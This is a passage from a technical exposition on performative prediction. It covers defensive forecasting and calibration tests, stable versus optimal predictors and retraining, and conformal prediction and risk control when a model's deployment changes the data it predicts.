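A short list of tests gives a weak guarantee. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) considers the case where the only test is the constant 1, which requires the forecasts to match the outcomes on average. Defensive forecasting then just repeats the previous outcome as a forecast of 0% or 100%. In the threshold epidemic, this produces forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1 and outcomes of 1, 0, 1, 0. Every forecast is completely wrong, yet the total of the forecasts never differs from the total of the outcomes by more than one.

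Richer kernels rule this out. Perdomo and Recht describe one, due to Vovk, that keeps the error sum below √(2T) for every test function with values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. It also covers narrow tests that pick out forecasts near a particular number, such as a test that equals 1 at 30% and falls to zero at 29% and 31%. The bound is weaker for narrow tests because their sides are steep, so halving a test's width means the forecaster needs about twice as many rounds for the same guarantee.

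Foster and Hart point out that when g is continuous, the event has almost the same probability after all forecasts close to p, so pooling those forecasts can't hide large errors. A method that passes these tests must therefore make most of its forecasts close to fixed points. On the main road from the earlier sections, any such method will end up publishing about 50%. For the bank run, the guarantee doesn't determine which of the three fixed points the forecasts will be close to.

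Vovk and colleagues also ran K29 on simulated data. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost identical to a standard estimate based on the running frequency. They then added 1,000 zeros, and the forecasts fell fairly quickly. When they added 1,000 ones after that, the forecasts rose again but lingered around 50%. So K29 can follow ordinary patterns as well as stay calibrated on data chosen to defeat it, although these tests were small and none of the data reacted to the forecasts.

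Forecasts of more than two outcomes are harder to handle. Foster and Hart note that a method guaranteeing smooth calibration for leaky forecasts can be used to find approximate fixed points of any continuous function, which is a demanding computation in many dimensions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, avoid this computation with a version of K29 that chooses a probability distribution over forecasts. Their approach is efficient with many outcomes and also allows discontinuous tests. But their guarantee is an average over the random draw with the outcome held fixed, so it holds when people know the distribution but not when they see the drawn forecast before responding.

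### Learning from live responses

K29's guarantee covers the forecasts made by an algorithm that corrects itself after every outcome. A school or hospital may prefer to learn a forecasting rule during a trial period and then stop updating it. Perdomo proved that this is possible even though the responses during the trial depend on the forecasts.

Suppose a school runs K29 for n students. Before each student arrives, the record so far determines a rule that turns any features x into a forecast. The school applies the rule, tells the student's teachers the forecast, observes whether the student graduates and updates the rule. After n students, it has used n rules. For each new student, it picks one of these rules uniformly at random and issues its forecast.

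For m tests with values between −1 and 1, Perdomo's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the trial data, the resulting forecaster satisfies

|average of c(x, p)(y − p)| ≤ R(n)/n + 4√((log m + log(1/δ))/n)

for every test c. Here R(n) is the largest error sum that the algorithm can have after n rounds. K29 with a kernel built from the m tests has R(n) ≤ √(mn), provided that the tests are continuous in p, so the first term is at most √(m/n).

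The new forecaster uses each of the n past rules equally often, so its expected error on a test is the average of their expected errors. K29 directly controls only the errors that actually occurred in the trial, which had one student per rule. But each student was drawn at random, so the difference between the actual and expected error has mean zero in every round, whatever happened before. Over n rounds, these differences mostly cancel, and their sum grows only like √n. This accounts for the second term, which includes log m because the bound must hold for all the tests at once.

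The six rounds of the epidemic illustrate the construction, although six is far too few. A forecaster who picks one of those rounds at random and publishes its forecast will publish 100% a third of the time, 0% half of the time and 50% a sixth of the time. The average forecast is 42%, while 67% of outbreaks become epidemics. The gap of 25 points is the error sum of 1.5 divided by six, and the bound on this gap shrinks as the trial gets longer.

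The trial may have to be long. With 100 tests and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.21 after 10,000 students and 0.02 after a million. Because the bound applies to an average over all students, an average error of 0.02 allows an error of 0.2 within a group if the test picks out only a tenth of them. These are worst-case figures, and real errors may be much smaller. But Perdomo notes that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate without further assumptions, because even the error in estimating a coin's bias shrinks no faster than that.

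The theorem needs no assumption about the shape of g, which sets it apart from earlier work on performative prediction. The response can jump at a cut-off, as it does when counsellors give extra attention to every student whose forecast is below a certain number. (With suitable tests, the forecaster is also performatively stable, a property that the next section defines.)

It does need outcomes to lie in a bounded range, which is automatic for events that either happen or don't. It also needs outcome performativity, with students drawn independently from a fixed population. The proof relies on this because it assumes that a 60% forecast has the same effect whether it comes from an early rule or a late one. If teachers learn to distrust the forecasts, or the budget for extra help runs out, the trial no longer describes what will happen afterwards. A school that keeps running K29 is safer here,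 because the bound on its own record holds even if the responses change.

### What the tests cannot see

Consider a health agency that publishes 1/2 or 1/2 + α with equal probability, where α is a small positive number. Perdomo uses this mixture with a milder response, in which the event's probability is one point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. In the threshold epidemic, the event always follows the forecast 1/2 and never follows 1/2 + α. The average of c(p)(y − p) is therefore

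¼[c(1/2) − c(1/2 + α)] − ½α c(1/2 + α).

If c is continuous and bounded, both terms vanish as α shrinks. The agency can therefore come as close as it likes to passing any finite list of continuous tests, although each forecast is wrong by about 50 points. A discontinuous test that equals 1 at exactly 1/2 and 0 elsewhere gives an average of 1/4 for every α.

The result of an ordinary calibration check depends on how the checker groups the forecasts. Suppose α is 0.1 percentage points.

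| Method of checking | Forecasts in the group | Average forecast | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| By exact value | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| By exact value | 50.1% | 50.1% | 0% |
| In bins, with a bin from 45% to 55% | Both | 50.05% | 50% |
| In bins, with an edge at 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| In bins, with an edge at 50% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 0% |

Whether a binned test detects the fault depends on where the bin edges fall. The test misses it if one bin runs from 45% to 55% and detects it if there is an edge at 50%, and both are common choices. Continuous tests also miss the fault, but they have no edges, so a checker cannot change the verdict by moving a boundary slightly.

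Forecasters can also achieve calibration at each published value by rounding randomly, if people don't react to the rounded number. In Perdomo and Recht's version, the algorithm calculates a forecast privately and publishes a nearby point on a grid. If the grid has steps of five points, a forecast of 89% is published as 90% with probability 4/5 and as 85% otherwise, so the average stays at 89%. With a suitable grid, the bound on the error sum grows like T^(2/3), which is slower than T. But the proof assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on which way the forecast is rounded. In the threshold epidemic, an epidemic either always or never follows a given published number, so no choice of grid helps.

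Vovk and colleagues defend continuous tests by arguing that nobody who measures forecasts with finite precision could detect the fault. This is convincing for an outside observer, but not for the policy makers in the example, who are assumed to treat 50.0% and 50.1% differently. If they could not tell these forecasts apart, their response would not jump there. If their readings are blurred or their cut-offs vary, g becomes continuous and the forecasts have to settle near genuine fixed points. Continuous tests are therefore weakest when someone acts on a sharp threshold.

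Whether someone can rely on such forecasts depends on how they trade the sceptic's contracts. An insurer who sells one contract per outbreak, at a price equal to the forecast, almost breaks even over time. So does anyone whose purchases change gradually with the price, as long as α is small enough. Perdomo and Recht describe this as being able to pretend, in hindsight, that the outcomes were coin flips with the published probabilities. But a trader who buys one contract when the forecast is 50.0% and sells one when it is 50.1% wins every time, making about 50 cents on each one-dollar contract.

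A policy maker with a cut-off is in the trader's position but takes the forecast at face value. On reading 50.0%, the policy maker expects an even chance of an epidemic and does nothing, and an epidemic always follows. It would be more useful to read 50.0% as "epidemic" and 50.1% as "no epidemic", as someone who knew how the agency worked could do, but acting on that knowledge would change g and make those readings unreliable.

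Even when the stated probability is right, the guarantee applies to the forecaster's record as a whole, not to any single forecast. K29 picks a number that balances past mistakes, so its 70% forecast need not reflect any evidence about tomorrow. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* (2023) that a good calibration score is no sign of expertise, since anyone can achieve one. They recommend judging forecasters by squared error instead, which is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score measures how much outcomes vary among occasions with the same forecast, so it counts against forecasters like the one in the first section who published 32% every morning.

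In the threshold epidemic, the mixture of 50.0% and 50.1% forecasts has a squared error of about 0.25, the same as always publishing 50%. A checker who scores the two forecasts separately attributes all of this error to bad calibration. A checker who pools them finds almost perfect calibration and attributes the same error to a lack of refinement.

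## Stable predictors and optimal predictors

Squared error gives a fair comparison of two weather forecasters because both face the same days. Models that affect outcomes are harder to compare. Suppose a school has used one dropout model for a year and is considering a replacement. The school can score the replacement on last year's students, but the help those students received depended on the old model's forecasts. If the school had used the replacement, teachers would have helped different students, and some outcomes would have changed. The replacement could therefore look better on last year's data but do worse once the school adopts it.

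In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt developed the theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Their definitions of a stable predictor and an optimal predictor differ only in the data used to evaluate the alternatives. A predictor is stable if no alternative has a lower expected loss on the data that results from deploying that predictor. It is optimal if no alternative has a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the data that results from its own deployment.

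### Whose data the rival faces

Let R(f, h) be the expected loss of predictor h on the data that result from deploying predictor f. The performative risk of f is R(f, f), its loss on the data that it produces itself. Then

f is performatively stable if R(f, f) ≤ R(f, h) for every rival h,

f is performatively optimal if R(f, f) ≤ R(h, h) for every rival h.

For a single public forecast and squared error, the formula from the first section gives

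R(p, q) = (q − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The best forecast on the data that p produces is q = g(p), so p is stable exactly when it is a fixed point of g. The performative risk of p is (p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)). The first term measures miscalibration, and the second is small when the outcome is nearly certain. An optimal forecast may therefore be somewhat miscalibrated if it makes the outcome more predictable.

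The table applies both definitions to the response functions from earlier sections.

| Event | Stable forecasts | Their performative risk | Optimal forecast | Its performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 30% | 0.21 | 30% | 0.21 |
| Run on the bank | 10%, 60%, 90% | 0.09, 0.24, 0.09 | 100% | 0.054 |
| Jam on the main road | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Threshold epidemic | None | – | 50% | 0.25 |

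The two definitions agree for rain, as they always do when forecasts have no effect. They also agree for the main road, but only because that response is symmetrical around 50%. For the bank run, none of the three stable forecasts is optimal. Publishing 100% leads to a run about 95% of the time, so the forecast is about five points too high, but it still has a lower error than the stable forecasts because the outcome is nearly certain. It is not stable, because a rival who said 95% would have a lower error on the same banks. In the threshold epidemic, an optimal forecast exists although no stable one does.

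The difference can also be slight. In an example from the 2020 paper, each person has a feature x that is either 1 or −1. If the response is g(x, p) = 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2(p − 0.5), forecasts are mildly self-fulfilling. The stable predictor forecasts 75% for x = 1 and 25% for x = −1, which exactly match the true rates, and its risk is 0.1875. The optimal predictor forecasts 83% and 17%. The true rates are then 77% and 23%, so it is overconfident, but its risk is slightly lower, at 0.1833.

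Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an analyst can check it using only data from the deployed model, by fitting the best model to those data and seeing whether it improves on the one in use. To check optimality, the analyst would have to know how every rival model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce, and no one has collected those data because the rivals haven't been deployed.

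### Retraining

Retraining means refitting a deployed model to recent data and deploying the new version, which may change the data again. A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged, so retraining amounts to a search for a stable model.

The 2020 paper gives a condition under which the search succeeds, ρ = εβ/γ < 1. The three letters have the following meanings.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model's parameters move by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times as much. The paper measures this with the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
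- β measures how much the data matter to the fit. If a data point moves, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β times as much.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. A large γ means a steep-sided bowl with a well-defined lowest point.

Retraining moves the model to the minimum of the loss on the current data. Suppose two versions of a model are a distance D apart. Their data are at most εD apart, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεD. If the losses have curvature γ, this shifts the minimum by at most ρD, where ρ = βε/γ. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two versions closer together, and Banach's theorem guarantees a single stable model to which retraining always converges.

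For one public forecast and squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the steepest slope of g, so the condition matches the one for repeated updating in the second section. The main road has ρ = 0.6. The bank run has ρ of about 1.25, which is why the newspaper's starting point determined where it ended up. Convergence slows as ρ approaches 1. Reducing the distance to the stable model by a factor of 100 takes about 9 rounds at ρ = 0.6, 44 at 0.9 and 458 at 0.99.

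All of these conditions are necessary. For instance, if the loss is linear in the parameters instead of bowl-shaped, retraining can jump between the two ends of the permitted range forever, however weakly the model influences the data.

### Where retraining leads

Convergence to a stable model does not guarantee that the model is good. The 2020 paper proves that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the greatest rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves. If the model's influence is weak and L is moderate, a stable model is close to an optimal one.

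But L can be large enough to make this bound useless. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. In a simple version, the model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, the data always equal z = 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. Both β and γ are 1, so ρ = 0.75 and retraining converges.

Starting from θ = 1, the data are z = 0.75 and the loss is −0.25 (lower is better). The best fit to these data is θ = 0.75, which would lower the loss to −0.28. But once the analyst deploys it, the data move to 0.56 and the loss rises to −0.14. The next refit would lower the loss to −0.16 on the existing data, but after deployment the loss is −0.08. The model ends up at θ = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest for any permitted value of θ, even though each refit improved the loss on the existing data.

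In this family of examples, the stable model is the worst one whenever ρ is above ½, yet retraining converges to it whenever ρ is below 1. Miller and colleagues show that the ½ threshold applies more generally. If ρ is at most ½ and the data's response meets a further condition, performative risk is bowl-shaped, so an analyst can find the optimum by gradual adjustment. Instead of retraining repeatedly, they recommend estimating how the data depend on the model, then choosing the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. This gives good results only if the estimate is good, and their guarantees assume that the model shifts the data linearly.

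### Why multicalibration implies stability

The condition ρ < 1 excludes responses with jumps. Perdomo avoided this restriction for binary outcomes under outcome performativity. Under squared error, a predictor that is multicalibrated against suitable tests is also stable.

The proof compares the real data with an imaginary data set that has the same people and forecasts, but where a biased coin toss decides each outcome and the event happens with probability equal to the forecast p. Let f be the predictor that issues the forecasts and h(x) a rival's forecast for someone with features x.

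1. The error of f is almost the same in both data sets. Since y is 0 or 1, y² = y, and so (y − p)² = (1 − 2p)y + p². In the imaginary data, y has an average of p for each forecast p. The two errors therefore differ by the average of (1 − 2p)(y − p), which is the multicalibration error for the test 1 − 2p.
2. No rival beats f on the imaginary data. There p is the true probability, and squared error is a proper scoring rule, so reporting h(x) instead of p cannot lower the expected error.
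3. The rival's error is almost the same in both data sets. By the same algebra, the difference is the average of (1 − 2h(x))(y − p), up to its sign. This is the multicalibration error for the test 1 − 2h(x).

If both multicalibration errors are at most η, the steps together give R(f, f) ≤ R(f, h) + 2η. The collection of tests must contain 1 − 2p, as well as 1 − 2h(x) for every rival h that the bound should cover.

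The two students from the first section, who both received a forecast of 60% but ended up with chances of 80% and 40%, show what happens when a test is missing. The school's forecast has a squared error of 0.24 in both the real and the imaginary data. A rival that forecasts 80% and 40% has an error of 0.28 in the imaginary data, where both students have a 60% chance, but only 0.20 in the real data. The school's predictor is not stable because the rival has a lower error in the real data. Step 3 fails because the test 1 − 2h(x), multiplied by the outcome minus the forecast, averages −0.08, which is the difference between 0.20 and 0.28. Multicalibration against this test would have ruled the predictor out.

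The K29 algorithm from the previous section can produce randomised forecasts that pass all of these tests, whatever the shape of g. This gives stable predictors even where retraining might never converge. But the proof does not show that they are optimal, because it does not involve the data that the rival would have produced. If the school had forecast 80% and 40%, teachers might have divided their time differently, and the rival's error might not have been 0.20.

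### One stable model can be too hard to find

Perdomo's theorem does not cover loan applicants who change their features to suit the model. In that wider setting, a stable model still exists if the data respond continuously to the model, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts) and the parameters lie in a bounded range. Retraining can fail to find it once ρ reaches 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that probably no efficient method can always find one.

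Finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, typically because of a theorem like Brouwer's, but for which nobody knows a fast general method. One of the hardest problems in the class is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Finding a stable model is at least as hard, even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model.

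The reason why such a small excess over 1 is enough lies in how they disguise a hard problem as an easy-looking one. Take any continuous function T with many inputs and outputs whose fixed points are hard to find. Let the data respond to the parameters θ as

G(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

with a loss for which the best fit simply copies the data. G has the same fixed points as T, so a stable model would solve the hard problem. But if λ is small, G barely differs from leaving θ where it is, and ρ is barely above 1. The price is that θ must be stable to a finer tolerance, because the gap between θ and G(θ) is only λ times the gap between θ and T(θ).

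The required ρ therefore depends on the tolerance. For models that are stable to within 0.001, the problem is already hard at a ρ of about 1.07. The change from easy to hard is abrupt, because efficient methods exist when ρ exceeds 1 by a sufficiently small multiple of the tolerance. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that a method that learns only by refitting the model needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

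These results concern models with many parameters. For a single public forecast with a continuous response, repeatedly halving the range still works.

### Mixtures of models

Randomising removes the difficulty, as it did for calibration. Suppose each case receives its forecast from a model drawn at random from a mixture. The mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss than the mixture on the data that the mixture produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proved that many standard learning algorithms produce stable mixtures, however outcomes respond to the forecasts.

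An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. The algorithms in question have no regret, which means that their average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. Farina and Perdomo showed that a mixture giving equal weight to the models from all T rounds is stable to within the average regret.

Regret and stability are compatible because both evaluate the rival on data produced under a different model. The best single model in hindsight is scored on the data as observed, with no adjustment for how they would have changed if that model had been in use. The observed differences in loss between each deployed model and the rival sum to at most the regret, and sampling noise cancels out on average, as it did for the trial period in the previous section.

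This result covers changes in features as well as outcomes, and it applies to ordinary methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each observation. It also covers retraining if each refit uses all the data so far instead of only the latest batch, and the analyst ends by drawing from all the past models instead of keeping the last. The result extends to several firms whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps, provided that each firm runs a no-regret algorithm. If people react to the whole history of models, the sequence is still stable on average over past rounds, but this no longer shows what would happen if a mixture of those models were used in the future.

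In the threshold epidemic, plain retraining never settles. If the agency instead publishes the share of past outbreaks that became epidemics, starting from 0%, its forecasts run 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57%. From then on, every second forecast is exactly 50%, and the others approach 50% from above. Half of the outbreaks become epidemics, and the mixture's squared error approaches 0.25. The best single predictor for the same outbreaks always forecasts 50% and also has a squared error of 0.25, so the mixture is stable in the limit.

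The individual models in this mixture are far from stable. An epidemic follows every forecast of exactly 50%, so a rival who forecast 100% would make no errors on that model's data. No epidemic follows the slightly higher forecasts, so a rival who forecast 0% would make no errors on the data from those models. The guarantee holds because a rival must use one model throughout and cannot adapt to the one the agency draws. It does not cover a forecast from one particular draw, and it no longer holds if the agency stops randomising and keeps a single model.

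Running a no-regret algorithm can also take many deployments. A social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a method that needs about d log(1/τ) deployments, ignoring smaller factors, for a model with d parameters and a tolerance of τ. With 10 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, that is roughly 50 deployments, compared with something like 10,000 under the general guarantee for gradient descent.

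The method extends repeated halving of a range. The analyst deploys a model near the centre of the possible parameter values and measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, the analyst can use the slope to identify a side of the range where no rival could beat the deployed model on that data. The analyst discards that side, deploys a model near the centre of what remains, and repeats until the remaining region is tiny. By then, almost every rival does no better than at least one of the deployed models on that model's data. The analyst can then calculate, without further deployments, weights for the mixture such that no rival beats it.

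Farina and Perdomo proved a lower bound of nearly the same size when τ is at most 1/d, so no method can do much better in that range. They also showed that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in this method's mixture gives a single model that is still stable. When ρ is above 1, the averaged model can be unstable. In the threshold epidemic, for example, the average forecast is about 50%, but no single forecast is stable.

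Both papers rely on convex losses for their main results, and Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which every mixture does worse than some alternative by at least 0.25. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so these guarantees don't directly apply to the largest models in use.

### Retraining on a model's own output

Language models create this kind of feedback when people publish model-written text and later models train on it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses an idealised version, with unlimited data and training that exactly reproduces the distribution of the training text.

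Suppose a fraction λ of each new training set comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh text from a source that the model does not influence. Each round of training then multiplies the difference between the model and the fresh source by λ. Even if 90% of the text is synthetic, the difference falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. The model still converges to the source if the share of fresh text shrinks slowly, for example as 1/t in round t, but not if it shrinks as fast as 1/t². With no fresh text, the idealised model does not change.

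Convergence is far slower when developers keep all the old synthetic text. If 10% of each round's additions are fresh, the difference shrinks only like t^(−0.1), so a tenfold reduction takes billions of rounds. Real training sets are also finite, and other researchers have found that models trained repeatedly on generated text can lose rare material or degrade in other ways. These effects cannot appear in an analysis that assumes unlimited data.

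Hardt also studied retraining when predictions strongly influence numerical outcomes, such as how long people watch a video. Suppose the average watch time is the video's quality plus twice the predicted watch time, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Plain retraining then produces ever larger predictions. A penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge, and the resulting predictions rank videos correctly by quality, but they are not calibrated. With a penalty weight of 4, the platform predicts a third of the quality score and observes an average of five thirds of it, so the average watch time is five times the prediction.

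### Stable and almost as wrong as possible

Perdomo showed that multicalibration, though a demanding standard, doesn't rule out bad stable predictors like the one Miller and colleagues constructed. The argument uses the mild response from the previous section, in which g(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 1/2 and g(p) = p − 0.01 for higher ones. No forecast is a fixed point, but each is wrong by only one percentage point.

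As in the threshold epidemic, a forecaster who publishes 1/2 or 1/2 + α with equal probability passes every continuous test in the limit as α shrinks. A check by exact value finds errors of only about one point here, compared with about 50 points in the epidemic. These forecasts are calibrated by almost any practical standard, and they are also stable in the limit.

They are nearly useless as predictions, however. The table shows the performative risk of publishing a single number.

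| Forecast published | Probability of the event | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.1925 |
| 49% | 50% | 0.2501 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 51% | 50% | 0.2501 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.1925 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

Forecasts near 1/2 have a squared error of 0.25, within 0.0001 of the largest possible for any forecast, and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are optimal, with a squared error 25 times smaller. They are no worse calibrated than any other single forecast, since each is off by one percentage point.

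Retraining would lead a forecaster away from the optimum. After publishing 0%, the forecaster sees the event happen 1% of the time and changes the forecast to 1%. The event then happens 2% of the time, so the next forecast is 2%. Each round of retraining lowers the error on the existing data by 0.0001, but the first round almost doubles the performative risk, from 0.01 to 0.0197. After 50 rounds the forecast reaches 50%, then alternates between 50% and 51%.

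These forecasts are bad because of their high squared error, and nothing in the example implies that they harm anyone. Squared error does not depend on whether the event is welcome. Here, forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same expected squared error, although the event happens 1% of the time after a forecast of 0% and 99% of the time after a forecast of 100%. In the newspaper example, the forecast with the lowest performative risk is 100%, and it leads to runs on about 95% of the banks.

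## Prediction sets and risk limits when deployment changes the data

People who use forecasts often want a range that will probably contain the outcome, or a limit on how often decisions go wrong. For example, a driver who knows that a journey will probably take between 28 and 52 minutes can allow 52. Statisticians call such a range a prediction set, and the probability that it contains the outcome is its coverage. For a yes-or-no event, the only useful sets are "yes" and "no", because a set containing both is always correct but uninformative.

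### Conformal prediction, and the step that fails

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into sets with a chosen coverage. Suppose engineers at a navigation app hold out 99 past journeys on a bypass when fitting their model. They sort the model's errors on those journeys by size and find that the 90th smallest is 12 minutes, so the app publishes each prediction plus or minus 12 minutes. If a new journey resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the published range contains the true time. A less accurate model gives wider ranges with the same 90% coverage.

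The ranking argument fails if the predictions change the journeys. Suppose the app predicts 40 minutes, which attracts so many drivers that every journey takes 10 minutes longer. The new errors are then larger than the old ones, so a new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the old errors followed a bell curve, coverage drops from 90% to about 61%.

The engineers can restore it by measuring the errors on 99 journeys made after the release. But they will probably also refit the model to those journeys, and the refitted model will change the traffic again. They need a range that is still valid once this process settles.

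### Coverage at the stable point

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies coverage on the data that a stable model produces. Its results depend on L, which measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the model moves by a distance d, the probability of any event changes by at most L × d. For a single public forecast of a yes-or-no event, L is the steepest slope of g, which is 0.6 for the main road and about 1.25 for the bank run.

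The coverage-transfer theorem concerns a model at distance d from the stable one. The analyst fixes this model, deploys it, and calculates the conformal sets from fresh data collected after deployment. If the target is 90%, these sets have at least 90% coverage on the deployed model's own data, by the ranking argument. The probability of any event, including the event that a set contains the outcome, differs by at most L × d between the deployed model's data and the stable model's data. Coverage on the stable model's data is therefore at least 90% − L × d, which is 87% when L = 0.6 and d = 0.05.

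Only the second step uses L. A bank that keeps its deployed model and recalibrates on fresh data gets 90% coverage no matter how strongly borrowers respond, as long as the response doesn't change afterwards. L matters if the bank wants to know about the stable model before reaching it.

The theorem also assumes that people respond to the model and not to the width of the sets, which is doubtful for drivers who see a range of 28 to 52 minutes. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies a case of this kind in robotics. A robot plans its path using a conformal error bound, and the agents around it react to the path. The method recalculates the bound from their new movements and repeats the process, searching for a fixed point of the bound itself.

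### The price of performativity

Getting close to the stable model takes more data when L is large, because a larger L magnifies small errors. Suppose g(p) = a + Lp, whose fixed point is a/(1 − L). If the forecaster's estimate of a is off by one percentage point, the estimated fixed point is off by 1/(1 − L) points. Halving a sampling error takes four times as much data, so the number of cases needed grows as 1/(1 − L)². Mahrous and Di Pietro call this factor the price of performativity.

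| L | Error multiplied by | Data multiplied by | Cases needed if 1,000 are enough at L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 11 | 11,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

They proved that no method producing informative sets can avoid this growth in the worst case. A method that retrains repeatedly, discards the early rounds and averages the later models comes close to this minimum growth if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped. Their more general method may need data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)³, which is 8 times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 1,000 times as much at L = 0.9.

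The worst case is a self-fulfilling response. If g slopes downwards, with g(p) = a − Lp, the fixed point is a/(1 + L) and errors in a shrink. On the main road, an error of one point in a moves the fixed point by about 0.6 points. A navigation company that planned its data collection for the worst case would collect far more data than it needed.

In simulations with a rising response and L up to 0.7, bringing coverage within two points of the target took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases. This has the predicted form, plus a constant that makes the relative increase smaller. The formula gives about 200 cases at L = 0 and 525 at L = 0.5, which is 2.6 times as many. Without the constant, it would be 4 times as many.

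Mahrous and Di Pietro also used real credit records to simulate borrowers who alter their features. As the manipulation increased, the coverage of prediction sets calibrated on the old records fell well below 90%. Retraining and recalibrating kept coverage close to 90%, but the intervals were much wider.

Estimates of the stable model need wider margins too. Each retrained model contains sampling error from its own round and part of the error from earlier rounds, because earlier models shaped its data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence regions that account for both errors. For a single forecast and a response with slope 0.8, the inherited errors eventually make the variance about 2.8 times what one round's sampling error would produce alone. A 95% confidence interval that ignores them then contains the stable forecast only about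 76% of the time. In simulations, Gao and colleagues found that intervals like this had seriously low coverage, even after many rounds of retraining. One of their test cases was a language-model system that learns from responses it has selected.

### When L reaches 1

The penalty becomes infinite at L = 1, and Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that beyond this point no method can guarantee useful sets with the right coverage for every possible response. Their proof uses two responses that are hard to tell apart. In one, the event's probability is 0.1 percentage points above the forecast, capped at 99.9%. In the other, it is 0.1 percentage points below, with a minimum of 0.1%. Both curves have a slope of 1 until they flatten out.

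The first response has its only fixed point at 99.9%, so "yes" is the only useful set with 90% coverage. The second has its only fixed point at 0.1%, so the only such set is "no". The forecaster has to know which response is the real one, but they are hard to distinguish. After a forecast of 50%, the event happens 50.1% of the time under the first response and 49.9% under the second. Forecasts near 0% or 100% make the responses easier to distinguish, but this still takes a few thousand cases. More data doesn't remove the problem, because for any number of cases, some pair of responses with a smaller gap is too similar to distinguish. The only safe set therefore contains both answers. When Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated such pairs with at least 5,000 cases, their method returned this useless set more than 99.7% of the time.

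This result concerns guarantees that hold for every response, so a particular response with L above 1 may cause no trouble. The bank run has an L of 1.25, but a newspaper that has settled at a forecast of 10% can publish the set "no run" and be right for 90% of banks. A low L doesn't guarantee useful sets either. On the main road, the stable forecast is 50%, so only the set containing both answers has 90% coverage.

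L also depends on how the analyst measures the distance between models. In one of Mahrous and Di Pietro's examples, a bank lends to applicants whose credit score is above a cut-off, and receiving a loan changes the chance of default. L is the size of that change multiplied by the greatest density of applicants along the score scale. If a loan changes the chance of default by 20 percentage points and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.2. If the same bank rescales its scores to run from 0 to 1,000, L is 0.0002. Mahrous and Di Pietro advise organisations to estimate L in pilot deployments and, if it is 1 or more, to reduce the model's influence on decisions. That advice makes sense for published probabilities, which have a natural scale, but is harder to apply to arbitrary scores or model parameters.

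Another option is to prepare for the worst-case response. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) constructs sets that remain valid when people change their features to suit the model. These sets don't depend on the result of retraining, but Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that they may be wider than necessary if the actual response is milder.

### Relaxing a rule in safe steps

A lender may care more about how many bad loans it approves than about the range of possible outcomes. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for keeping such a loss below a limit throughout a series of deployments. In the main example, a lender automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is below a cut-off and sends the rest to human reviewers. The loss is the share of all applicants who get automatic approval and later fall seriously behind on their payments.

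The lender starts with a cut-off of zero, so that reviewers see every application and the loss is zero. In each round it collects data under the current cut-off, then chooses the highest new cut-off for which

loss on the current data + margin for sampling error + τ × (increase in the cut-off) ≤ limit.

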